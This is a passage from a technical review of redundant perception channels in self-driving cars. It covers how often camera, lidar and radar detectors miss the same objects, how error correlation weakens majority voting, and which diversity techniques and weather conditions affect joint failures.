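Better camera detectors reduce the misses that camera and lidar share, but only modestly. StreamPETR's overall mAP is 55.0%, nearly twice that of the weakest camera detector, yet pairing it with the lidar detector in place of the weakest one reduced joint misses by only about a sixth for pedestrians and a tenth for cars. StreamPETR found 42% of all pedestrians but only 27% of those the lidar detector missed.

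Cao and colleagues also varied the lidar detector, and found that joint misses became rarer as either detector improved. They do not report enough data to calculate ρ for the other pairs. The contrast between object types also appeared in two other datasets, KITTI and Waymo, so it is not specific to nuScenes, although the value of ρ might be. In these two datasets, 11% to 15% of pedestrians were found only by the camera detector, compared with 4% to 5% of cars.

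### From missed boxes to dangerous misses

Many of these misses would be harmless. Weast would count only failures that could lead to a crash, which excludes missing a parked car 50 metres off the road or missing an object in one image out of 60. Cao and colleagues count both kinds of miss. They check their 20-second recordings twice per second and count each miss separately, so one hidden parked car could add about 40 joint misses.

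Counting only lasting misses of relevant objects would give a much lower joint failure rate, but not necessarily a lower correlation between the sensors' failures. A detector may miss an object briefly because its confidence score dips, and there is little reason for the other detector's score to dip at the same time. A miss that lasts several seconds is more likely to have a lasting cause, such as a parked van blocking the view, which may affect both sensors.

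The number of missed objects also depends on the rule for matching predictions to real objects. Cao and colleagues count an object as found if, seen from above, the predicted and true boxes overlap by more than 30% of the area they cover together. This rule tolerates larger errors for larger objects. A box around a 4.5-metre car can be about 2.4 metres too far forward and still count, while an error of about 0.4 metres is too much for a pedestrian whose box is 0.7 metres wide. A camera detector that detects a pedestrian but misjudges the distance by half a metre would therefore count as having missed them, although the car could still brake in time.

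The results of Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest how much such choices can affect the measured miss rate. They accepted any detection within 2 metres and used a lower confidence threshold. TransFusion-L missed only 15% of pedestrians in their study, compared with 51% in the other, although the two groups may not have counted exactly the same pedestrians. SpatialDETR, one of the camera detectors, missed 47%. The share of pedestrians missed by both detectors could be anywhere from 0% to 15%, and would be 7% if they failed independently. The actual figure is unknown because Kuznietsov and colleagues analysed each detector separately.

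Neither study can include joint failures in which an object left no trace in any sensor's data, because annotators can only label objects they find in the recordings.

Cao and colleagues' results show that using different sensors is not enough to make misses independent. This evidence does not refute Mobileye's design, whose channels follow objects over time, whose detectors are different, and whose second channel has radar as well as lidar. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have since argued, in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), that a long average time between failures is necessary but not sufficient for safety, and that developers must also eliminate unreasonable risks.

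### What radar adds

The older radars on the nuScenes cars often received no signal from important objects, though radar should help most in conditions where light-based sensors fail. *TransCAR* reports how many labelled objects within 50 metres returned no radar or lidar signal in the training recordings.

| Object | No radar signal | No lidar signal |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 20.4% | 0.6% |
| Truck | 26.8% | 2.4% |
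| Car | 36.1% | 4.5% |
| Bicycle | 63.7% | 1.4% |
| Traffic cone | 69.6% | 1.5% |
| Pedestrian | 78.2% | 0.3% |

These figures are a lower limit on what a separate radar channel would miss, since a single reflection may not be enough to recognise an object. In the lidar column, for example, nearly every pedestrian returned at least one point, yet lidar detectors miss many pedestrians. Most of these misses must therefore come from having too few points or from misinterpreting them.

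A radar that receives nothing from 78% of pedestrians cannot serve as a second pedestrian channel on its own. Paired with a camera detector that misses 58% of pedestrians, as StreamPETR did, it would leave at least 36% undetected by either sensor, because 78% and 58% add up to 136%. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different recordings.

The figures come from one set of radars and don't show the limits of the technology. *TransCAR* attributes the missing signals partly to the radars' low position and narrow vertical field of view, and suggests mounting them on the roof. Newer radars may also do better, and Mobileye is developing its own for self-driving cars.

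*DeepFusion* (2022) gives examples of what a camera can add. A radar detector missed partly hidden parked cars and detected distant ones poorly, and a lidar detector missed heavily hidden cars. Networks that also received camera images found these cars. Because those networks fused the sensor data, the examples do not show that a separate camera channel would have found the same cars. Neither *DeepFusion* nor *TransCAR* counts how often separate radar and camera channels miss the same object, and Cao and colleagues leave radar for future work.

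### What dependence does to a majority vote

Berk and colleagues calculated in 2017 how much such correlations would matter for a car with three identical sensors and a majority vote. In their hypothetical case study, which uses no measured errors, each sensor makes one safety-relevant error per 10 million hours on average, and the vote fails when at least two sensors are wrong at the same time.

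If the errors were independent, the vote would fail about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ times per hour. An error correlation of only 0.00001 raises the failure rate to about 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour, which is seven million times as high.

The size of this factor depends on what counts as one trial, as does the saving that Gottschalk and colleagues calculated. Berk and colleagues count each 0.05-second measurement as a trial. With one-hour trials, the same correlation would make failures only about 100 times as frequent. The failure rate with correlated errors is nearly the same in both cases, about 3ρ times that of a single sensor.

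Berk and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of one system error in 10 million hours. The table shows how reliable each sensor would have to be and how long an error-free test would have to last to demonstrate that reliability with 95% confidence. The rows for correlations of 0.01 and 0.40 are not in their paper but were calculated with the same model.

| Error correlation ρ | Each sensor may fail once in | Test without any error |
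|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 3,000 hours | 5,900 hours |
| 0.01 | 300,000 hours | 570,000 hours |
| 0.40 | 7.4 million hours | 14 million hours |
| 1 | 10 million hours | 19.2 million hours |

At ρ = 0.40, the correlation between the camera and lidar detectors in nuScenes, the vote would fail about three-quarters as often as a single sensor, and the test would be only about a quarter shorter. The correlation could be very different for sensors that almost never fail. But Mobileye's estimate of tens of thousands of hours holds only if the correlation is far below 0.01, and nobody has shown that it is that low for cameras and lidars.

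*Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2018) is a German paper on validating the perception of automated vehicles. In it, Berk, Schubert and colleagues expected only weak dependence between sensors with different measuring principles, but they had no data on this and called for more research.

They also pointed out that a car's sensors are not always all usable. A camera may be of little use at night, or dirt may cover the lidar. They suggested assuming in the calculation that three sensors are available perhaps 80% of the time and two the other 20%.

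This makes a large difference even if the remaining errors are independent. With only two sensors working, misses are about twice as frequent as with a single sensor if both must report an object, and ghosts are about twice as frequent if one report is enough. If only two sensors work 20% of the time, that error's average rate is at least 0.4 times the single-sensor rate, however rarely the vote fails when all three work.

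## Which technique helps most when all are tried on the same task?

Nobody appears to have compared all five methods on one realistic task. The closest comparison is a set of small experiments from 2021, in which Gottschalk and colleagues varied the training images, the architecture, the starting weights, the loss and the viewing direction of each network's input. Among networks trained without a special loss, those given different views of an object had the lowest error correlation ρ, and different training images lowered ρ more than a different architecture did. But a lower ρ often did not reduce joint failures, because the networks also became less accurate.

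### Data, architecture and starting weights

The first experiments used EMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten letters, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The standard network was tiny, with two convolutional layers and one final layer. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks that shared or differed in training data, architecture and initialisation. When the data differed, the networks learned from separate halves of the training set. When the architecture differed, one network had a third convolutional layer. When the initialisation differed, one network drew its starting weights from a uniform distribution and the other from a normal one.

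They trained each combination ten times and reported ρ and the average accuracy. They did not report joint failure rates for these pairs, so the rates in the table come from the earlier formula, p² + ρp(1 − p).

| What differed | Letters: ρ | Each network fails | Both fail | CIFAR-10: ρ | Each network fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22% |
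| Initialisation | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 27.8% | 23% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 8.9% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 27.9% | 23% |
| Training images | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 33.9% | 26% |
| All three | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 33.7% | 26% |

Training the channels on different images clearly lowered their correlation (ρ), while the other two changes had no effect on it. None of the three reduced joint failures. On letters, a higher failure rate almost exactly cancelled out the benefit of the lower correlation. On CIFAR-10, using separate images made joint failures more common.

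The initialisation test was very unlikely to show an effect. Even the pairs in the first row must have differed in their random draws, because ρ would otherwise have been close to 1. Changing the distribution of the starting weights added little to that difference.

The drop in accuracy is harder to explain. Gottschalk and colleagues write that every network learned from only half of the training data, so that the pairs with shared data would have no advantage. If so, a network's accuracy should not depend on which half its partner saw. Yet networks in the pairs with different data made 17% more errors on letters and 22% more on CIFAR-10. Judging by the CIFAR-10 results of Jiang and colleagues, halving the training set would cause an increase of about that size. So the networks with shared data may have used the whole set, though the paper does not support that reading.

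If the networks with shared data were in fact trained on all of it, the table shows that a developer with one fixed dataset is better off not splitting it. A developer who can collect a second dataset of the same size might do better. If ρ fell as it did here while each network kept its accuracy, joint failures would drop from 6.5% to about 5.4% on letters and from 22% to 21% on CIFAR-10.

A year earlier, Doran and Reif had split a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits in half and trained a network on each half, using three versions of one network. Networks trained on half of the digits classified 99.3% to 99.6% of the test digits correctly. Combining the outputs of the two networks gave 99.50% to 99.57%, slightly less than the 99.51% to 99.61% of networks trained on all the digits. Adding the second network therefore did no more than make up for the data lost in the split.

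### Errors made with confidence

Eckhardt and Lee traced shared failures to inputs that are hard for every channel. If difficulty were the only cause, ρ should be zero among inputs of equal difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this by using the networks' uncertainty as a measure of difficulty. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all the probability on one class. For each test image, they added the entropies of the two networks' outputs, then sorted the images by this sum into eight groups of equal size.

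The correlation did not fall to zero in any group. Among the eighth of the letters with the most uncertain outputs, it was about 0.44 for networks trained on the same images and 0.27 for networks trained on separate ones. Among the half with the most confident outputs, it was at least 0.96 regardless of what the researchers varied.

The sorting partly explains this. Two networks that are both nearly certain seldom give different answers, so when one is wrong the other usually is too. Mislabelled images would have the same effect. These are still the worst errors for a redundant system, because neither a disagreement nor an uncertain output reveals them.

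### A loss that acts on errors

Next, Gottschalk and colleagues trained two networks together with an extra loss. Call the networks A and B. For each training image, the loss adds up two terms:

−[A is wrong] × log(1 − b) − [B is wrong] × log(1 − a)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The number b is the probability that B gives to A's answer, and a is the probability that A gives to B's answer. The researchers averaged this over the images, multiplied it by a weight λ and added it to the usual cross-entropy loss.

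Suppose the letter is a g and A reads it as a q. The first term is −log(0.4), or 0.92, if B gives q a probability of 60%, and 0.11 if B gives it 10%. Both terms are zero when both networks read the letter correctly, so the loss doesn't encourage differences on the many images that both get right, whereas negative correlation learning rewards differences on those images too.

It has two weaknesses as a loss for redundant channels. First, B can lower its term by moving probability from q to any other letter, including y, which would leave both channels wrong. The loss therefore discourages the channels from giving the same wrong answer, but not from both being wrong on the same image, and only the cross-entropy moves B towards g. Second, the loss does little to keep a network useful. If A answered z to every image, the extra loss would be close to zero as long as B read the letters correctly.

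In the experiment on letters, the networks' average accuracy without the extra loss was just over 91%, and their "joint accuracy" was about 93.5%. Joint accuracy peaked almost one percentage point higher at λ = 7.5, where ρ was near 0.5 and the networks were slightly less accurate. At λ = 200, ρ was below 0.3, but average accuracy had fallen to roughly 72%. If both networks were equally accurate there, even independent errors would have coincided on about 8% of the letters, more than the 6.5% for a pair trained without the extra loss.

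The paper defines joint accuracy in two ways, and the meaning of the one-point gain depends on which definition applies. The first is the share of images on which at least one network is right. The second is the accuracy after adding up the two networks' probabilities. The numbers fit the first definition better. Both networks in an ordinary pair fail on 6.5% of letters, so at least one is right on exactly 93.5%, while the paper elsewhere gives about 92% for the summed output of two networks.

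On that reading, the loss cut joint failures by about a seventh, from 6.5% to a little over 5.5%. That would make it one of the few diversity losses with a measured benefit for a 1-out-of-2 system, and the only change to how these pairs were trained that clearly lowered joint failures. The gain came mostly from letters that the networks classified with low confidence. In the least confident group, ρ fell from 0.44 to 0.07, while in the four most confident groups it stayed at 0.96 or above.

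Gottschalk and colleagues also tried a loss that penalised the correlation of the errors directly. It pushed ρ below zero but improved the system less than the loss above. Other losses, which forced the outputs themselves to be independent or opposed, made training uncontrollable.

### Five networks instead of two

With five networks, the extra loss covers all ten pairs. The table gives averages over 30 training runs on letters. The last row is a separate calculation for five independent networks that are each right 91% of the time. The paper's own figures for independent networks do not match the accuracy stated for that calculation.

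| Training | Mean ρ | At least one right | At least three right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.67 | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 0.65 | 96% | 92% | 84% |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.53 | 97% | 90% | 76% |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 0.43 | 93% | 64% | 30% |
| Independent errors | 0 | 99.999% | 99.4% | 62% |

If the five networks' errors were independent, all five would misread about six letters in a million. The actual networks all misread about 40,000 in a million, and the best setting of the loss reduced that only to about 30,000. Going from two networks to five had reduced the number of letters that every network misread only from about 65,000 in a million to about 40,000.

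The one-point gain at λ = 10 came with a two-point drop in the share of letters that at least three networks read correctly and a nine-point drop in the share that all five read correctly. A car that brakes when any network detects a pedestrian would benefit from the gain but might raise more false alarms.

At λ = 100, the loss made the networks very unequal. One kept an accuracy of 91%, while the other four fell to between 39% and 73%. The weak networks' errors were also more correlated with each other than with the good network's.

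### Different views of the same object

For the last experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors with 3D-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits stored as three-dimensional point clouds. They rotated each digit by a multiple of 20 degrees and flattened it into an image. Each of the five networks always received images of the digits from its own angle.

Without any special loss, the mean ρ was only 0.24. The single networks were wrong on 18% to 30% of the digits, but all five were wrong together on only 3%, so the other views covered about five-sixths of the best network's errors. The five separately trained letter networks all saw the same image. The best of them was wrong on about 9% of the letters and all five on about 4%, so the others covered only about half of its errors.

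These errors were still far from independent. If they had been, all five networks would have misread about 0.1% of the digits, given their individual accuracies. The actual share was 30 times that. A system also has to identify which network is right, and adding up the five networks' probabilities gave the correct digit only 89% of the time.

The extra loss did not help here. It changed almost nothing up to λ = 1. At λ = 100 it lowered ρ to 0.15 but raised the share of digits that all five networks misclassified from 3% to 12%. Different views may have already removed the errors that such a loss can separate.

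The comparison between views and other techniques is incomplete because Gottschalk and colleagues do not report results for five networks that all saw the 3D digits from the same angle. Some of the difference between 0.67 and 0.24 may come from the change to a dataset with only 10,000 training examples. Low accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the CIFAR-10 networks were about as inaccurate and had a ρ of 0.73. Rotated digits also overstate the diversity that real sensors provide, since Cao and colleagues found a ρ of 0.40 between a camera detector and a lidar detector.

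### Do larger studies give the same ranking?

The result for architecture is the least likely to generalize, because adding a third layer is a small change. Machida had already compared different learning algorithms, architectures and altered input images in another 2019 paper, and later studies made larger changes to architecture. Li and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Errors were strongly correlated between two convolutional networks and between two networks without convolution, but only weakly correlated across the two kinds. A difference in accuracy, which Li and colleagues did not try to remove, may partly explain the weak correlation.

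Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues give the best evidence on large networks, and their ranking partly agrees with the one from the toy images. Training on different data was again associated with the largest change. The joint failure rates below are calculated from their accuracies and error inconsistencies for networks paired with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Partner | What was new | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
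| Another ResNet-50 | Starting weights | 19.6% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 17.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | Architecture, larger labelled dataset | 16.7% |
| CLIP-S | Dataset and objective, with a last layer fitted to ImageNet | 15.6% |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Dataset and objective, with no training on ImageNet labels | 12.9% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Dataset and objective, with no training on ImageNet labels | 12.7% |

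ALIGN and CLIP learned to match images with text from the web, then classified ImageNet "zero-shot", without learning from its labels. Pairing the ResNet-50 with ALIGN leaves about a third fewer joint failures than pairing it with a retrained copy. Their training datasets were very large and collected separately, unlike the split halves, so the partner stayed about as accurate as the ResNet-50.

The study cannot show how much of the gain is due to the data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out that their categories build on each other, because a new objective or dataset usually comes with a new architecture and new training settings. The models whose errors differed most tended to have both a new objective and new data.

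In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) compared mixed architectures with ensembles trained by variants of negative correlation learning, a loss-based method. Mixing architectures made the networks differ more in their predictions, their internal activations and the parts of the image they relied on.

That does not make the mixed groups better. Rosales and colleagues formed all 364 possible groups of three from 14 networks. The more often one member of a group was right where another was wrong, the less the group's averaged output tended to improve on its best member, probably because weak members create many such differences. Under majority voting, most groups did worse than their best member. The researchers compared groups by accuracy, not by how often all three members failed.

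Different architectures did better than different views in the closest recent comparison, reversing the earlier order. In the simulated town of Nagao and Machida (2026), five different detectors on one image had less than half the object-level joint error of one detector on five camera images. The comparison was uneven, though, because the four offset cameras each reached a mean average precision of only 0.21 to 0.39 when scored against the central view. All the cameras also fed the same network, whereas each rotated view of the digits had its own.

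The five detectors also have a smaller lead when mistakes are counted per image instead of per object. All five made at least one mistake on 23% of the images, while the single detector made at least one mistake in all five camera views on 26%. One detector with one camera made at least one mistake on 31%.

### The comparison that is missing

No later study seems to have repeated the 2021 comparison with modern networks, and none of these experiments includes separate teams. A useful test would start from two copies of a good pedestrian detector, both trained on all the available images, and then change one thing at a time: the dataset, the team, the architecture, the loss or the sensor. Every pair would get the same number of labelled images, the same computing budget and the same tuning effort. The dataset would need two tests, one with a split of the existing images and one with a second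 collection of equal size, because they measure different things.

The main result should be the share of real pedestrians that both channels miss, with confidence thresholds set so that every pair raises the same number of false alarms. Otherwise a pair could look better just because it reports more pedestrians everywhere. The comparison should also include each channel's own miss rate, so that readers can tell whether the result changed because the channels miss different pedestrians or because their individual accuracy changed.

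Such a test also has to be large. Suppose two copies both miss 5% of pedestrians and a technique lowers this to 4.5%, about the same gain that different architectures brought on ImageNet. If the two pairs were tested on separate samples, researchers would need about 28,000 pedestrians in each sample for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Testing both pairs on the same pedestrians would reduce that number, but several images of one pedestrian provide much less information than images of several pedestrians. The researchers would also have to train each pair several times, since a difference of half a point could easily come from the random starting weights.

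## Does measured diversity survive a change in conditions?

Channels usually disagree more in unfamiliar conditions, but they can fail together more often too, so more disagreement does not necessarily mean more diversity. Such a distribution shift can also change how much the channels' disagreement reveals about their errors. As a hypothetical example, two road-sign classifiers each read 1,000 signs in clear air and 1,000 in fog.

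| Result | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 920 | 580 |
| Exactly one right | 60 | 240 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 12 | 80 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 8 | 100 |

In fog, disagreement rises fivefold, from 68 signs to 340. Each classifier's errors rise sixfold, from 50 to 300, and joint failures rise ninefold, from 20 to 180. Agreement also becomes less reliable: the classifiers are wrong on 12 of the 932 signs on which they agree in clear air (1.3%), and on 80 of 660 in fog (12%).

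The error correlation ρ rises only from 0.37 to 0.43, and joint failures would have risen faster than single failures even if ρ had stayed at 0.37. When one channel fails, the other also fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which increases with the failure rate p. For joint failures to rise only sixfold in the example, ρ would have to fall to 0.14. If failures are rare and ρ is much larger than p, joint and single failures rise by roughly the same factor.

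### Why networks disagree more on unfamiliar images

One explanation is that the shared training images constrain the networks less on unfamiliar inputs, so their answers differ more. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Each ensemble had five networks that differed only in their random seeds.

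The shifted images were of three kinds. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are new collections that follow the procedures used to collect CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but includes shrunken ImageNet photographs. CIFAR-10C and ImageNet-C add artificial blur, fog and other corruptions to the original images.

For each image, they split the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

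uncertainty of the average prediction = variance between the networks + average uncertainty of the single networks

Here, uncertainty is one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. It is 0 for a network that is certain and 0.5 for one that splits its probability evenly between two classes. If unfamiliar images made the networks disagree more, the variance should be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones even where the individual networks are equally uncertain.

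The variance was higher on shifted images overall, but nearly the same for images with equal single-network uncertainty. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. The overall variance was higher mainly because the shifted sets contained more images for which every network had high uncertainty. For example, if the variance is 0.01 on easy images and 0.10 on hard ones, increasing the share of hard images from 10% to 40% raises the average variance from 0.019 to 0.046, even though the variance for each kind of image stays the same.

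Retrained copies therefore seem to have no special diversity under unfamiliar conditions, which is one reason some researchers train networks to disagree under those conditions. Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that performed equally well. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

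Researchers assembled groups of four networks with mixed architectures and similar accuracy, drawing from pools of 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. On shifted images, these groups did about as well as a single network that matched their accuracy on the original images. The result concerns averaged outputs, so it doesn't show how often all four networks failed together.

### Predicting disagreement after a shift

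You can often predict how much networks will disagree in new conditions from how much they disagree in old ones. Earlier researchers had plotted many networks' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on the original test, and the points often fell on a straight line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) did the same for agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer. They used hundreds of networks and more than 20 benchmarks. Where accuracy fell on a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

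The lines are straight only on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the lines for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog are:

accuracy in fog = 0.834 × original accuracy − 0.228

agreement in fog = 0.870 × original agreement − 0.239

These lines can be used to estimate how joint failures change, although Baek and colleagues did not do so. In a hypothetical example, two pairs of networks all have 95% accuracy on the original images, but one pair disagrees on 6% of the images and the other on 4%. The earlier formula J = (2e − D)/(2 − s) gives each pair's joint failure rate J from the error rate e, the disagreement D, and the share s of joint failures in which the two wrong answers differ. In this example, s is assumed to be one half throughout.

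| | Original images | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Each network wrong | 5% | 12.6% |
| More diverse pair: disagreement | 6% | 13.3% |
| More diverse pair: joint failures | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| Less diverse pair: disagreement | 4% | 10.0% |
| Less diverse pair: joint failures | 4.0% | 10.2% |

The more diverse pair still has fewer joint failures in fog, but the reduction shrinks from a third to about a fifth. Its joint failures triple, while single failures rise by a factor of 2.5. A higher s in fog would increase joint failures further.

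The pattern has exceptions. For six of the eight shifts that Baek and colleagues examined most closely, the line explained at least 97% of the variation in accuracy and in agreement. For images of cancer tissue (Camelyon17), it explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% in agreement. For photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam), the figures were 74% and 42%. On CIFAR-10.2, another re-collection of CIFAR-10, both lines fitted well but their slopes differed significantly. The matching slopes also seem specific to neural networks, since other kinds of classifier did not show them.

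Asare's brain-scan models look like another exception, because they were almost equally accurate on the original test but differed widely on scans from another source.

In *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023) found that the lines break down as networks become badly calibrated, meaning their confidence no longer matches how often they are right. They tested 19 networks on CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C, which contain 18 corruptions at five levels of severity. Only 22 combinations of dataset, corruption and severity gave a strong line for all four of their measures of disagreement. None was at the highest severity, so predictions from a mild corruption, such as light fog, may not extend to a severe one.

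A developer can check without labels whether agreement still follows a line, but the check requires a collection of networks and unlabelled images from the new conditions.

### Does disagreement still reveal errors?

In 2021 experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that retrained networks disagreed with each other about as often as each was wrong. If that were always true, a car could estimate its error rate on the road without labels. Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement and error rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning, for example, that an answer given by 70% of the networks is right 70% of the time.

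Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, tested whether calibration holds under distribution shift. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, starting with images on which the networks mostly agreed and gradually adding images with more disagreement. Calibration got worse on both datasets as they added these images, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10.

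The gap between disagreement and error is at most the calibration error, so the guarantee is weakest where the networks disagree most. Checking the calibration in new conditions also requires labelled images, which a developer could use to measure the error directly.

Kirsch and Gal found that the disagreement rate estimated the error rate better than its guarantee implied. The actual gap between the two rates levelled off, and error on CINIC-10 kept rising almost linearly with disagreement. Even so, the disagreement rate was not a safe substitute for the error rate.

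Even this can fail under a larger shift. The networks that Jiang and colleagues trained on photographs were each wrong on 72% of sketches but disagreed on only 25%. They agreed on the other 75%, and both can have been right on at most 28%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 47%. When these networks agreed, they were therefore wrong more often than right. A monitor that raised an alarm only when the channels disagreed would have missed all of these shared errors.

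Disagreement can also indicate that conditions have changed, whether or not the answers are wrong. Schirmer and colleagues measured how well it separates corrupted images from ordinary ones, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. On CIFAR-10C, comparing only the networks' top answers scored 58% at the mildest severity and 79% at the highest. Comparing their full probabilities raised the score at the highest severity to about 84%. These scores are too low to judge a single image reliably, but a rise in disagreement over thousands of images would be easier to detect.

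### Different architectures on corrupted images

Rosales and colleagues tested a range of architectures on ImageNet and on a version of it with artificial corruptions. The table gives some of their accuracies for a corruption called Lines.

| Network | Type | Original images | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 75.9% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 78.3% | 40.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Convolutional, from an automated search | 74.8% | 51.1% |
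| ResNeXt-101 | Convolutional | 82.9% | 51.9% |
| Swin, smallest version | Transformer | 81.3% | 55.3% |
| DeiT-base | Transformer | 83.3% | 64.1% |

EfficientNet-B7 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on the original images but 16 percentage points more accurate on the corrupted ones. The original test therefore did not show which network would be the better second channel under this corruption.

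The study does not report joint failures, but its accuracy figures limit how common they can be. ResNet-50 fails on 65% of the corrupted images and DeiT-base on 36%, so the two can fail together on at most 36%. Two copies of ResNet-50 would fail together on 42% even if their failures were independent. The mixed pair is therefore better however much its failures overlap, but mainly because DeiT-base is more accurate on corrupted images. Two copies of DeiT-base would also fail together on at most 36%.

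Even if ResNet-50 and DeiT-base failed independently, their joint failure rate would rise almost sixfold, from 4% on the original images to 23% on the corrupted ones. Their individual failure rates rise by factors of only 2.7 and 2.2.

Rosales and colleagues also scored the diversity of three networks' predictions from 0 (all agree) to 1 (all differ). On images that the group misclassified, the score for mixed architectures rose from 0.51 on ImageNet to between 0.67 and 0.77 on four corruptions. The score for three ResNet-50 networks trained with negative correlation learning rose from 0.46 to between 0.59 and 0.69. Mixed architectures therefore remained more diverse under corruption. The increases also suggest that wrong answers differ more often after a shift, which helps a system detect errors by comparing outputs but does not give a 1-out-of-2 system a correct channel.

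Across the 364 groups of three, the members' average accuracy predicted how much combining them helped on corrupted images better than either diversity measure did. Groups with more varied predictions were not reliably better. Training with a loss that balanced individual and combined accuracy made ensembles more resistant to three of the four corruptions, but directly rewarding different predictions did not improve resistance.

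### Which conditions affect several sensors

Separate networks cannot help much if the same weather degrades both of their inputs. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify camera, lidar and radar faults by cause as hardware, environmental, calibration, software or synergistic (several different causes interacting). Environmental faults matter most here because one cause outside the car can affect every sensor at once.

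| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, snow or ice | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Airborne dust, or dirt on the sensor | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Fog | Affected | Affected | Largely spared |
| Darkness | Affected | Spared | Spared |
| Interference from other vehicles' sensors | Spared | Affected | Affected |

The classification shows which sensors a condition can affect but doesn't rate how severe the effect is. Rain weakens radar signals, for instance, but bad weather generally degrades radar less than the other two sensors. Possenti and colleagues also released software with 94 routines that add such faults to recorded sensor data at four levels of severity. A developer using it to study joint failures would have to apply the same cause to all the sensors at matching severities. Adding snow to the camera images alone would make the lidar look like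 a better backup than it is.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, corrupted camera and lidar data together by adding simulated weather to nuScenes recordings. They tested a camera detector (DETR3D), a lidar detector (CenterPoint) and several detectors that fuse both sensors in one network. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) in per cent at the highest severity and includes BEVFusion-MIT as the example of a fused detector.

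| Condition | Camera alone | Lidar alone | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| Night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Rain | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Fog | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Snow | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

In the heaviest snow, both separate detectors are practically useless, so no rule for combining them could help. Night and sunlight have little effect on the lidar, partly because the simulation leaves the lidar data unchanged at night and adds only a little noise in sunlight. The simulated rain removes lidar points at random, but real rain might remove them mostly from the distant objects that are also hard to detect with the camera. The separate detectors would then miss more of the same objects than they do in the simulation.

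A condition that disables only one of the two sensors still removes the redundancy. At the middle severity of snow, the camera detector has lost 91% of its original score and the lidar detector about half, so the car is close to having a single channel long before both fail.

In ordinary driving, Cao and colleagues found that their lidar detector missed 39.8% of objects, including the 31.2% of all objects that the camera detector also missed. If darkness made the camera detector miss everything, joint misses would rise to 39.8% even if the lidar detector performed the same. The share of objects that exactly one detector finds would also rise, from 31% to 60%, so the sensors would seem to complement each other better even though the camera contributed nothing.

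### Lidar and radar when the camera is blind

Driving data recorded in real bad weather tests more directly whether a second channel works when the first fails. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) sorted the driving sequences of K-Radar, a dataset recorded in many kinds of weather, by how much of the camera image was visible. In 9 of the 58 sequences, snow, rain or fog covered the whole image and no object was visible. A separate camera channel would miss every object in those images, so every miss by the other channel would be a joint failure.

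Two detectors that use only lidar and radar also did worse in those sequences. L4DR's bird's-eye-view average precision for cars was 77.0% when the camera image was clear and 59.0% when the camera was covered. For 3D-LRF, it was 68.8% and 38.8%. Mobileye similarly puts cameras in one channel and radar and lidar in the other, though it uses different detectors. The lidar–radar channel still works when the camera is covered, but not as well as a test in clear weather would suggest.

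The type of weather matters too. L4DR scored 89.7% in fog and 80.9% in light snow, but 59.3% in sleet and 53.8% in heavy snow. In normal weather it scored 76.8%, less than in fog, so the sequences must also differ in traffic or surroundings. Weather is probably not the only reason for the gap between clear and covered images either. Park and colleagues did not test radar alone, so their results do not show how much of L4DR's remaining performance comes from radar.

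### Fused detectors are a poor guide to separate channels

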